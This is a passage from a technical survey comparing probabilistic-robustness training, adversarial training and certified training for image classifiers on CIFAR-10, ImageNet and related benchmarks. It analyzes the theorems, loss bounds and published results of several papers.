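Robey and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to ignore a small fraction of perturbations. One theorem concerns linear classifiers that separate two classes of points in $d$ dimensions. The classes are Gaussian, centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. Perturbations are uniform over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, which is smaller than the length of $\mu$. An input counts as a failure if more than a fraction $\rho$ of its perturbations cause an error. For any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and one half, the gap between the lowest achievable failure rate and the lowest achievable error rate on unperturbed inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, but at $\rho = 0$ it does not shrink.

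The reason is again that random noise in high dimensions rarely crosses a flat boundary. To keep all but a fraction $\rho$ of the ball on the right side, an input only needs to be at a distance of about

$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\epsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

from the boundary. To keep the whole ball on the right side, it has to be at distance $\epsilon$.

Take two equally common classes whose centers are each at distance 2 from the midpoint, perturbations of length up to 1, and 3,072 dimensions, as in a CIFAR-10 photograph:

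| Requirement | Distance needed from the boundary | Inputs that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any perturbation | 0 | 2.3% |
| At most 1% of perturbations cause an error | 0.04 | 2.5% |
| At most one perturbation in a billion causes an error | 0.11 | 2.9% |
| No perturbation causes an error | 1 | 15.9% |

All four rows describe the same classifier and differ only in how they define failure. When the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between them for every value of $\rho$, so even worst-case training loses no ordinary accuracy. If one class is rarer, worst-case training moves the boundary further toward that class and loses some ordinary accuracy. For a fixed positive $\rho$, that loss vanishes as the dimension grows. Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

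An attacker who can make any change of length up to 1 succeeds on 15.9% of the inputs in this example. The attacker moves the input straight toward the boundary, into the cap of the ball that a tolerance of one in a billion leaves out.

The other theorem is about how many training examples a learner needs. It applies when each answer is scored as right or wrong and the perturbations cover the whole allowed region without giving positive probability to any single point. For every threshold $\rho_0$ below one half, there is a family of classifiers for which learning with a tolerance between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$ takes about as many examples as ordinary learning, but learning with zero tolerance takes about $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ times as many.

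Robey and colleagues build the family by choosing $m$ inputs, where $m$ is roughly $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$. Each classifier has tiny pockets of errors beside some of these inputs, and the family includes every possible pattern of pockets. A learner with zero tolerance has to find the best pattern, which means answering $m$ separate yes-or-no questions. If the tolerance is at least $\rho_0$, the pockets are too small to count, so every classifier gets the same score and there is nothing to learn.

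So the saving comes from treating a classifier with no pockets as equal to one with a pocket beside every input, though the two are very different for an attacker. The saving is also modest at realistic tolerances, about a factor of 20 when the tolerance is one in a million. It grows without limit as $\rho_0$ approaches zero, but the theorem concerns specially constructed families and doesn't establish that neural networks on photographs behave the same way.

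Neither theorem limits what an attacker can find in the ignored fraction. CVaR includes the tail, but averaging can dilute a small pocket of high loss almost completely. A one-in-a-billion pocket with a loss of 5 adds only 0.0000005 to the average over the worst 1%. A network that Robey and colleagues trained with their algorithm on CIFAR-10 classified only 0.71% of test photographs correctly under an iterative attack.

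### Searching for the widest region of errors

A search that follows the slope of the loss can find pockets that random sampling would miss. Zhao proposes keeping the search from adversarial training but changing its target. If we picture the loss around a photograph as a landscape, ordinary adversarial training looks for the tallest peak. To reduce the fraction of perturbations that cause errors, it may be better to look for the widest one:

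$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \gamma} k(x+\delta)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest allowed perturbation, and $k(x')$ is the radius of the largest ball around $x'$ in which the network gets every input wrong. Zhao hopes that training on the center of such a ball will also correct many of the errors around it.

The exact problem is intractable, so *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an approximate method called AT-PR. It runs the usual iterative search from several random starts to find misclassified versions of the photograph. It then explores outward from each version to estimate its distance from the decision boundary, and trains on the one that is farthest away. Suppose one version has a loss of 5 but is only 0.01 from the boundary, while another has a loss of 2 and is 0.05 from it.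 Ordinary adversarial training would use the first because its loss is higher, but AT-PR uses the second because it is farther from the boundary. If the version with the highest loss is also the farthest from the boundary, both methods train on the same example.

The repeated searches slow training. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that AT-PR took 160 seconds per pass through the data, more than five times as long as ordinary adversarial training. The searches can also miss regions. If only 1% of random starts lead into a region, ten searches have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

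Width is also an imperfect measure of volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius of another has only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. A ball of errors can therefore be wide and still be a negligible share of the allowed perturbations, while a thin or irregular region with no large ball inside it could contain far more of them. Still, the distance from a misclassified point to the boundary indicates how far the errors extend. If the boundary is flat, the misclassified point with the most room around it is the one furthest past the boundary, and moving the boundary away from the photograph reduces both the volume of errors and the worst-case loss. AT-PR may therefore keep much of the benefit of ordinary adversarial training even where its argument about volume is weak, but an attacker can still use a tall, narrow peak that it passes over.

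### Sampling adversarial examples and reweighting them

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also use search to reduce the volume of errors, but they derive their method from a bound on probabilistic robustness. They define two distributions over images $x'$. The distance distribution favors images close to the original photograph, and the victim distribution favors images with a high loss:

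$$p_{\text{dis}}(x') \propto e^{-c_1\|x'-x\|^2}, \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x') \propto e^{c_2 L(\theta, x', y)}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strong these preferences are. Multiplying the distance and victim distributions gives an adversarial distribution, $p_{\text{adv}}$, which favors images that are both close to the original and badly classified. Zhang and colleagues reason that such images will become harder to find if training pushes the two distributions apart.

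Let $\mathrm{PR}$ be the probability that the network classifies a random image from $p_{\text{dis}}$ correctly. They prove that

$$\mathrm{PR} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\log Z_{\text{vic}} - H(p_{\text{dis}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})}{\gamma_*}.$$

In this formula, $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. $H$ is the entropy of the distance distribution, $Z_{\text{vic}}$ is the constant that makes the victim distribution's probabilities sum to 1, and $\gamma_*$ is the lowest value of $c_2 L$ on any misclassified image.

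The bound is much simpler than it looks. Writing out the divergence cancels both $Z_{\text{vic}}$ and the entropy, and the numerator becomes $c_2$ times the average loss under $p_{\text{dis}}$. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least $\log 2$, so the bound implies

$$\mathrm{PR} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_{\text{dis}}}[L(\theta,x',y)]}{\log 2}.$$

If a classifier's average loss under random perturbation is 0.07, it must classify at least about 90% of the perturbed images correctly. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be large if its average is small. An average loss of 0.69 or more gives no such guarantee.

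The paper's abstract wrongly describes $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\|p_{\text{vic}}) - \log Z_{\text{vic}}$ as a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. Probabilistic robustness cannot exceed 1, but this expression is about 2,700 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with Gaussian noise of width 0.1 when the loss is small. Maximizing it still improves the real bound, because the entropy of the distance distribution is fixed.

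But maximizing it is the same as minimizing the average loss under random noise, which is ordinary noise training. The derivation uses the search only to draw samples. Zhang and colleagues sample images from the adversarial distribution, which contains too many high-loss images, and correct for this by weighting each image in proportion to $e^{-c_2 L}$. They prove that with enough samples per photograph, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of noise training. In the exact method, down-weighting extreme examples therefore cancels the effect of searching for them.

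In practice, Zhang and colleagues instead generate one perturbed image per photograph and normalize the weights across a batch of 256 different photographs. The original weights would give the hardest photographs almost no influence, so they reduce $c_2$ in the weights from 0.42 to 0.001. With the smaller constant, the method hardly down-weights extreme examples. An image with a loss of 10 has only 1% less weight than an image with no loss, rather than 98.5% less.

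Zhang and colleagues analyze this version too. As the batch grows, its gradient approaches that of a tilted loss with $t = 0.419$, with slightly less weight on the most vulnerable photographs. For the ten losses in the earlier example, a tilted loss with this $t$ would be about 1.34, compared with a mean of 0.59 and a maximum of 5. The tilted loss is never below the mean, so it also gives a valid lower bound on probabilistic robustness, but a looser one than plain noise training, which gives the tightest bound in the family.

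This analysis assumes that the algorithm draws exact samples from the adversarial distribution, which seems doubtful with the published settings. The sampler, Langevin dynamics, takes 100 steps that each combine a random nudge with a move toward images that are closer to the original or have a higher loss. At Zhang and colleagues' step size of 0.3, the random nudges should have width 0.77 under the standard theory, but theirs have width 0.001. With so little randomness, the sampler mostly searches for the image that best combines a high loss with a small distance from the original. In practice, Probabilistic Adversarial Training looks more like adversarial training with a distance penalty than like noise training. That would help explain why its networks keep some accuracy under deliberate attack, which networks trained only on noise usually lose.

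Zhang and colleagues attribute an important part of the improvement in probabilistic robustness to the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, removing the weights lowered a large network's score under the strongest noise from 67.1% to 64.0%. But a smaller network scored 59.8% with or without them. The weights differ from one another by only about 1%, so the larger network's gain may plausibly be due to chance variation between training runs.

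## In image classifiers, which objective holds up outside its training conditions?

Researchers have compared the two objectives on wider noise than in training, stronger attacks, and distortions left out of training. Networks trained to make errors rare are usually more accurate under moderate random noise, but nearly all of them fail under deliberate attack. Networks trained on worst-case changes keep part of their accuracy under attack and lose less accuracy as the noise widens. However, they still misclassify most images under unfamiliar kinds of attack, and their robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

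### Two comparisons that seem to disagree

Robey and colleagues compared their CVaR method, which trains on the worst fraction of random perturbations, with other kinds of training on CIFAR-10. Each color value could change by at most 8/255. They drew 100 random perturbations of each test photograph and counted the photographs that the classifier labeled correctly under at least 99% of them. They also ran an iterative attack on each photograph.

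| Training | Clean accuracy | Right on at least 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

CVaR training beat standard adversarial training by six points under random perturbations and kept almost all of its clean accuracy. But it did no better than ordinary training against adversarial attacks.

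The trade-off looks worse on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. DALE, the adversarial method that did best there under random perturbations, had 93.9% clean accuracy and 52.0% accuracy under attack, and 89.2% of its images passed the 99% test. CVaR had 95.0% clean accuracy, and 91.7% of its images passed the test, 2.5 points more than with DALE. But its accuracy under attack was 3.1%, 49 points lower. These results depend on the tolerance $\rho$, which Robey and colleagues chose by cross-validation. Smaller values raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy.

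PRBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is much broader, with 229 trained networks across 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. Its tests include several attacks, as well as random noise at the training limit and three wider ones. The main finding is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training on random noise gives almost no protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness.

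The two comparisons gave similar results under attack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced the accuracy of PRBench's noise-trained network to zero and left the adversarially trained one with 46.3%. The CVaR network kept 33.5% accuracy against a 20-step iterative attack but 0.0% against another attack allowed to make the same changes, so the iterative attack had evidently missed errors.

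The results seem to conflict on random perturbations. In PRBench, the adversarially trained network passed the 99% test on 98.0% of photographs, compared with 94.9% for the network trained with noise and 92.6% for the one trained with CVaR.

### Which photographs count

The disagreement comes mostly from the denominator, because PRBench leaves out every photograph that a network misclassifies before any perturbation. Zhang and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong label under noise isn't meaningful robustness, and they think including these photographs in the earlier code was probably a mistake. But Robey and colleagues' measure requires the correct label, so a photograph that stays misclassified counts as a failure.

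PRBench counts only the photographs a network classifies correctly without noise, which isolates the damage done by noise, while counting every photograph measures how often the network is right. Both can be useful, but PRBench's method favors networks with low clean accuracy because it leaves out the photographs they misclassify. It excludes 16% of the test set for the adversarially trained network, probably including many of the hardest photographs, and only 6% for the noise-trained network.

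Multiplying each score by clean accuracy accounts for the missing photographs. For adversarial training, 98.0% of 83.8% is about 82%. This is approximate because it counts every photograph misclassified without noise as a failure, though a few may get the right label on 99% of noisy copies.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 network) | Clean accuracy | Passes the 99% test, among photographs correct when clean | Passes, among all photographs (approximate) | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
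|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89% | 0.0% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 85% | 44.0% |

The 82% for adversarial training almost exactly matches what Robey and colleagues reported. At the training radius, a method that trains on random perturbations again handles them best, beating standard adversarial training by about seven points. Even ordinary training does slightly better than adversarial training against random perturbations.

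The two comparisons still give conflicting results about which noise-based method works. Robey and colleagues found that plain noise training was no better than ordinary training and that CVaR was far better. In PRBench, plain noise training did best and CVaR did worse than ordinary training. Both comparisons used 20 samples per photograph for CVaR, so sample count doesn't explain the difference. The result for training on random perturbations in general seems more reliable than the result for any one method.

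### Wider noise

PRBench trained its CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and also tested them with uniform noise of up to 0.12, nearly four times as much. For these tests, Zhang and colleagues report the average share of perturbations that keep the right label, which is a less demanding measure than the 99% test. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives approximate scores over all photographs:

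| Training | Noise up to 0.03 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.10 | Up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 72% | 58% | 45% |
| Uniform noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| AT-PR | 86% | 85% | 84% | 82% |

Adversarial training starts about ten points behind uniform-noise training, but it loses four points as the noise widens, while uniform-noise training loses 27. Their scores cross at a noise radius between 0.08 and 0.10, around three times the training radius.

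Gaussian-noise training stays ahead of standard adversarial training for longer and roughly ties with it at 0.12. Its training noise was probably stronger than uniform noise. Among photographs the ordinary network classified correctly when clean, it kept the right label on 76% of uniform perturbations at a limit of 0.08, but only 62% of Gaussian ones. Tests with Gaussian noise are also harder because the noise is probably stronger. At the widest setting, the approximate scores over all photographs are 77% for adversarial training, 66% for Gaussian-noise training and 46% for uniform-noise training.

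A flat boundary helps explain why adversarial training transfers so well to wide noise. Suppose all 3,072 color values of a photograph matter equally, and measure distance to the boundary by adding up the changes that point toward it. An attacker who moves every value by 8/255 in the worst direction covers a distance of about 96. Uniform noise of up to 0.12 can change individual values by more, but most of the changes cancel out, so their total has a standard deviation of 3.8. A photograph that withstands the attack is therefore about 25 standard deviations from an error under the wider noise.

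Training against the volume of errors transfers very weakly to the worst case. A classifier can correctly label 99% of uniform perturbations of up to 8/255 when the photograph is only 2.3 from the boundary. An attacker can cover that distance by changing each color value by 0.2/255, a fortieth of the allowed amount.

But whether adversarial training does better under wide noise depends on the network. PRBench also includes five transformers, a newer kind of network, all pretrained on other images. After the same multiplication, uniform-noise training beats standard adversarial training on four of the five, even at 0.12. On the largest, ViT-Large, uniform-noise training scores about 89% and standard adversarial training about 86%, while ordinary training reaches 87%. AutoAttack reduced every noise-trained transformer to zero, while those with standard adversarial training kept between 38%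 and 43%.

Adversarial training improves resistance to noise in the photographs a network gets right, but on these CIFAR-10 networks the standard version lowered clean accuracy by about 11 to 18 points compared with ordinary training. If the only threat is random noise of roughly known strength, training on similar noise looks like the better choice, and it is much faster. Adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy and extra training time if someone might attack the network, or if the noise could be much wider than expected and no good pretrained network is available.

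### Why a small gap between training and test scores is not robustness to new attacks

Zhang and colleagues list better generalization as one advantage of training on random perturbations. Zhao also cites theoretical and experimental evidence that the resulting robustness carries over well from training data to test data. Both mean that a network scores almost as well on new photographs as on its training photographs when the perturbations are of the same kind.

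On CIFAR-10, the gap in probabilistic robustness at the training radius was 4.8 points for uniform-noise training and 11.4 points for adversarial training. These gaps must cover all photographs, because adding 11.4 points to the adversarially trained network's published test score of 99.6% would give more than 100%.

A network can have a small gap between training and test accuracy because it does badly on both sets of photographs. Under a 20-step attack, the noise-trained network got 0.09% of training photographs and 0.05% of test photographs right, a gap of 0.04 points. The adversarially trained network got 74.5% and 49.5% right, respectively. Its 25-point gap is a sign of serious overfitting, but its test accuracy is still about a thousand times higher than the noise-trained network's.

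The same thing happens with wider noise. At 0.12, the gap falls to 2.3 points for uniform-noise training and is 12.0 points for adversarial training, although adversarial training's test score is about 13 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the larger gap. As a network's parameters change, the worst perturbation of a photograph can change abruptly, so the loss that adversarial training minimizes is less smooth than an average over random perturbations. Because of this roughness, their upper bound on the gap has an extra term that doesn't vanish as the number of training photographs grows. The theorem covers new photographs under the same allowed changes, but not wider perturbations or new kinds of attack.

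### Methods that combine search with volume

In PRBench, AT-PR, which Zhang and colleagues designed to search for wide regions of errors, comes close to combining the advantages of both objectives. Compared with standard adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 2.5 points higher, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3 points lower, and its approximate scores under random noise were two to three points higher. But it is slow to train. A variant of adversarial training that is faster to train did about as well. It picks the perturbation that most changes the network's predictions, instead of the one with the highest loss. Its clean accuracy was 87.6%, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.8%, and it scored about 83% over all photographs at a noise limit of 0.12.

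*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested AT-PR on CIFAR-10 and did not reproduce its advantage in clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, AT-PR had 80.3% clean accuracy and standard adversarial training had 82.0%. Under an iterative attack, the figures were 40.6% and 45.8%.

Their own method searches for adversarial examples that are close to the original photograph and gives slightly less weight to the most extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two networks and two datasets, with random noise at scales up to 0.2. They compared it with standard adversarial training, among other methods:

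| Dataset and network | Right under noise of 0.2: adversarial | Right under noise of 0.2: probabilistic adversarial | Under attack: adversarial | Under attack: probabilistic adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.0% | 80.6% | 45.8% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 46.5% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.9% | 59.8% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 59.0% | 67.1% | 24.0% | 17.3% |

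The noise scores again appear to leave out photographs whose clean versions the network misclassifies. One network with 50% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 scores 92% at a noise scale of 0.1, which would hardly be possible if every photograph counted. Over all photographs, the gains at a noise scale of 0.2 are roughly 3 to 6 points, and the losses under attack are 5 to 15 points. The gains shrink to 1 to 3 points against the best other method in each comparison. At a noise scale of 0.1, the published scores are at most 1.5 points above those of standard adversarial training.

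Zhang and colleagues consider the loss under attack consistent with their aim, since the method deliberately puts less weight on extreme cases. But they don't compare it with a network trained only on random noise, which is the obvious alternative for someone willing to give up protection against attacks. PRBench's results suggest such a network would have much higher clean accuracy and might also do better under moderate noise.

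The same experiments show that adversarial training can fail when the search for adversarial examples is weak. One baseline trains on examples found in a single step. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it had 87.2% clean accuracy, but a 20-step attack using the same kind of change reduced its accuracy to 0.01%. Robey and colleagues also used single-step training on CIFAR-10, but got 43.5% accuracy under attack. Training on weak examples can produce a network that is no more robust than an ordinary one, and developers won't notice unless they test it with a stronger search.

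### Attacks of a new kind

All of these tests change each pixel separately by a limited amount. A photograph that has been warped or had snow added may differ from the original by far more than 8/255 at many pixels and still be easy for a person to recognize. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark to test whether adversarial training protects against changes like these.

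Researchers trained 48 networks against eight attacks, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two of the attacks are common ones. One limits the change to each color value, and the other limits the straight-line length of the whole change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The researchers then tested networks trained against one or both of these on the other six attacks: elastic warping, fog, snow, a textured pattern called Gabor noise, distortion of the image's compressed JPEG form, and an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes.

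Accuracy alone is hard to compare across attacks of different strength, so Kang and colleagues added up a network's accuracy at six distortion sizes and divided it by the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training directly against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developers had known about the attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against per-pixel attack | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
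|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel limit of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel limit of 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel limit of 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Length limit, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both limits, best setting | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training gave the network considerable protection against attacks not used in training, but strengthening the training attack beyond a certain point reduced that protection. Raising the per-pixel limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against the per-pixel attack by 17 points but lowered the average score against unseen attacks by almost five, a loss that a developer who tested only the per-pixel attack would have missed.

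Training against both common attacks at once, using whichever produced the higher loss, took twice the computation and added only 0.2 points. Other combinations did worse. Training against the per-pixel attack and elastic warping together never scored as high against warping as Kang and colleagues did by training on moderate warping alone. Adding attacks to the training set therefore doesn't reliably protect a classifier against more attacks, even the ones added.

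Kang and colleagues' comparison predates the CVaR method, so the closest thing to volume training in it is random augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches raised a standard network's average score on unseen attacks from 13.2 to 16.2. AugMix, which mixes several random edits of each image, raised it to 23.2 and also raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The AugMix score more than doubled on snow but stayed at 1.8 on the JPEG attack. These networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so their scores aren't perfectly comparable with those in the table, but AugMix's ten-point gain is still far smaller than the 37 points from the best length-limited adversarial training.

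Random versions of the new distortions had little effect on the classifiers, but optimized versions made them misclassify images with high confidence. A network can therefore handle random snowfall well and still fail when an attacker chooses how bright each snowflake is.

In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the suite to nineteen attacks and chose eight for the main test. They set the distortion at a level where, according to a study with human participants, people could still recognize the images. Later work on latent adversarial training, which perturbs a network's hidden activations, used this suite too. The revision reports plain accuracy under attack. These are the results for ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

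| Attack left out of training | Ordinary | Per-pixel limit of 8/255 | Length limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Color glitches | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| JPEG distortion | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Colored polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
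| Average | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both kinds of adversarial training raise average accuracy across attacks several times over, but the network is still wrong at least 86% of the time on average. Protection varies a lot by attack. Length-limited training recovers 39.7% accuracy on JPEG distortion, but neither kind protects much against colored polygons.

Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy substantially here, from 76.1% to 56.1% for the length-limited network. With a much smaller limit of 1, the network had 69.1% clean accuracy and averaged 6.4% on the unseen attacks. CutMix, a random augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another, averaged 6.1% on those attacks and raised clean accuracy to 78.6%. So random augmentation can protect against new attacks about as well as mild adversarial training, without lowering clean accuracy. For stronger protection, the ResNet-50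 results favor adversarial training.

Larger networks with better pretraining weaken the case for adversarial training. DINOv2, a large transformer that learned from a huge image collection without labels or adversarial training, averaged 27.7% accuracy on the unseen attacks and 86.1% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network in the main comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, a smaller transformer, averaged 25.8% on the unseen attacks and 76.8% on clean images. Under the standard per-pixel attack, the adversarially trained network did better, with 57.1% compared with 15.3% for DINOv2. These results show that a network can resist new kinds of attack relatively well while remaining weak against the standard one. They don't show that adversarial training would be useless for DINOv2, because the two networks differ in size and training data as well as in objective.

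## What does training on a provable bound buy?

After adversarial training, a better search might still find a failure. Certified training produces networks for which a verification program can often rule this out by proving that no allowed change to a photograph alters its label. For the best standard networks of this kind, this can now be proved for about 65% of CIFAR-10 test photographs when each color value can change by up to 2/255. Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, and adversarially trained networks usually still do better against the strongest known attacks. The proofs also cover only the allowed changes.

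### Passing intervals through a network

If an attacker can change each color value of a photograph by at most $\epsilon$, each value lies in an interval of radius $\epsilon$ centered on the original value. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the interval calculation mentioned earlier, carries these intervals through the network layer by layer.

A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights. If the inputs have centers $c$ and radii $r$, the outputs have

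$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

Here $|W|$ is the table with every minus sign removed, because each input might move in whichever direction raises the output most.

A ReLU, the usual step between linear layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP only has to apply it to the ends of the interval:

$$l = \max(0,\, c-r), \quad u = \max(0,\, c+r), \quad c' = \frac{u+l}{2}, \quad r' = \frac{u-l}{2}.$$

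At the end of the network, IBP gives an upper bound $\bar d_i$ on how far the score of each wrong label $i$ can exceed the score of the right one. If every $\bar d_i$ is negative, the label is proved safe. For training, the bounds go into the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{\bar d_i}\Big).$$

The IBP loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, but it can be much higher. For the toy network from Müller and colleagues described earlier, the true worst-case loss is 0.55 and the IBP loss is 1.04.

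To see where the slack comes from, take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1. Two identical hidden units each copy $x$, and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. IBP calculates as follows:

1. The input has center 0.5 and radius 0.5.
2. Each hidden unit has the interval [0, 1], which the ReLU leaves unchanged.
3. The output has center $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ and radius $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so its interval is [−1, 1].

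The calculation treats the two units as though one could be 1 while the other is 0. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for two linear layers with no ReLU between them. The smallest correct radius is $|W_2W_1|\,\epsilon$, but IBP computes $|W_2||W_1|\,\epsilon$. Multiplying the weights before taking absolute values lets opposite signs cancel. In the example, $W_2W_1$ is 0 and $|W_2||W_1|$ is 2.

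### Why minimizing the bound constrains the network too much

If the hidden units in this example multiply $x$ by $w$ and the output multiplies their difference by $v$, the computed interval is $[-vw,\, vw]$ for positive weights. The true output is still always 0, so there is nothing to fix, but training on the bound pushes $v$ and $w$ toward zero. In a real network, two units usually differ a little, and shrinking the weights discards that difference, which may help to tell one class from another.

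The other way to tighten the bound is to avoid cancellation. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for every input box in a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. When all the weights are nonzero and $W_2W_1$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, this condition lets us choose only $2d-1$ of its $d^2$ signs freely. For $d = 100$, that is 199 of 10,000.

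The slack also builds up with depth. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers multiply the radius of a box by 10 to 100, while a ReLU reduces a large box by only about half. The width of the intervals can then dominate the IBP loss, so training mostly shrinks the intervals instead of teaching the network to separate the classes.

Networks trained on tighter bounds have consistently done worse than networks trained with IBP, even though we might expect a tighter bound to solve this problem. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work that explains this result by arguing that tighter bounds produce a loss that is much harder to minimize. Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP makes its own bounds nearly exact, whereas training on other bounds barely tightens them.

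### Small boxes and mixed losses

Müller and colleagues get around this with SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. For each photograph, it works as follows:

1. Run an iterative attack over the whole allowed set and keep the altered photograph with the highest loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius $\tau = \lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Move the altered photograph just far enough toward the original that a box of radius $\tau$ around it fits inside the allowed set.
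4. Pass only this small box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues prove that, under conditions that trained networks tend to meet, halving the radius of a ReLU's input box more than halves the average radius of its output box. Small boxes therefore accumulate much less slack.

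The training loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, because the box leaves out most of the allowed set and the loss may not reflect errors outside it. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a box with half the full radius contains less than one part in $10^{900}$ of the allowed volume.

Another approach is to mix the adversarial loss with the IBP loss for the full set. The simplest version, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

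$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

Researchers call a loss *expressive* if it can be adjusted continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. The weight on the IBP loss, $\alpha$, is often tiny. If the adversarial loss is 0.5, the IBP loss is 20 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the mixture is about 0.7. The true worst-case loss could be 1 or 10, so the mixture is not a guaranteed upper bound on it either.

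Training without a sound bound doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier produces them after training. The verifier starts with bounds tighter than IBP's. If these aren't enough, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off, and bounds each case separately. This can take many minutes per photograph. The training loss only has to produce a network that is robust and simple enough for the verifier to finish, which turns out not to require a sound bound.

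### How much the best networks can prove

The newest results are in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which introduces the AD-CERT method. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, limit 2/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | TinyImageNet, limit 1/255 |
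|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

At the smaller limits, the methods without a sound training bound are better than IBP on both measures. At 8/255, they gain several points of clean accuracy over IBP but almost no certified accuracy. SortNet, a network whose architecture restricts how fast any output can change as the input changes, does better there, with 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy. But it does much worse than AD-CERT at the two smaller limits.

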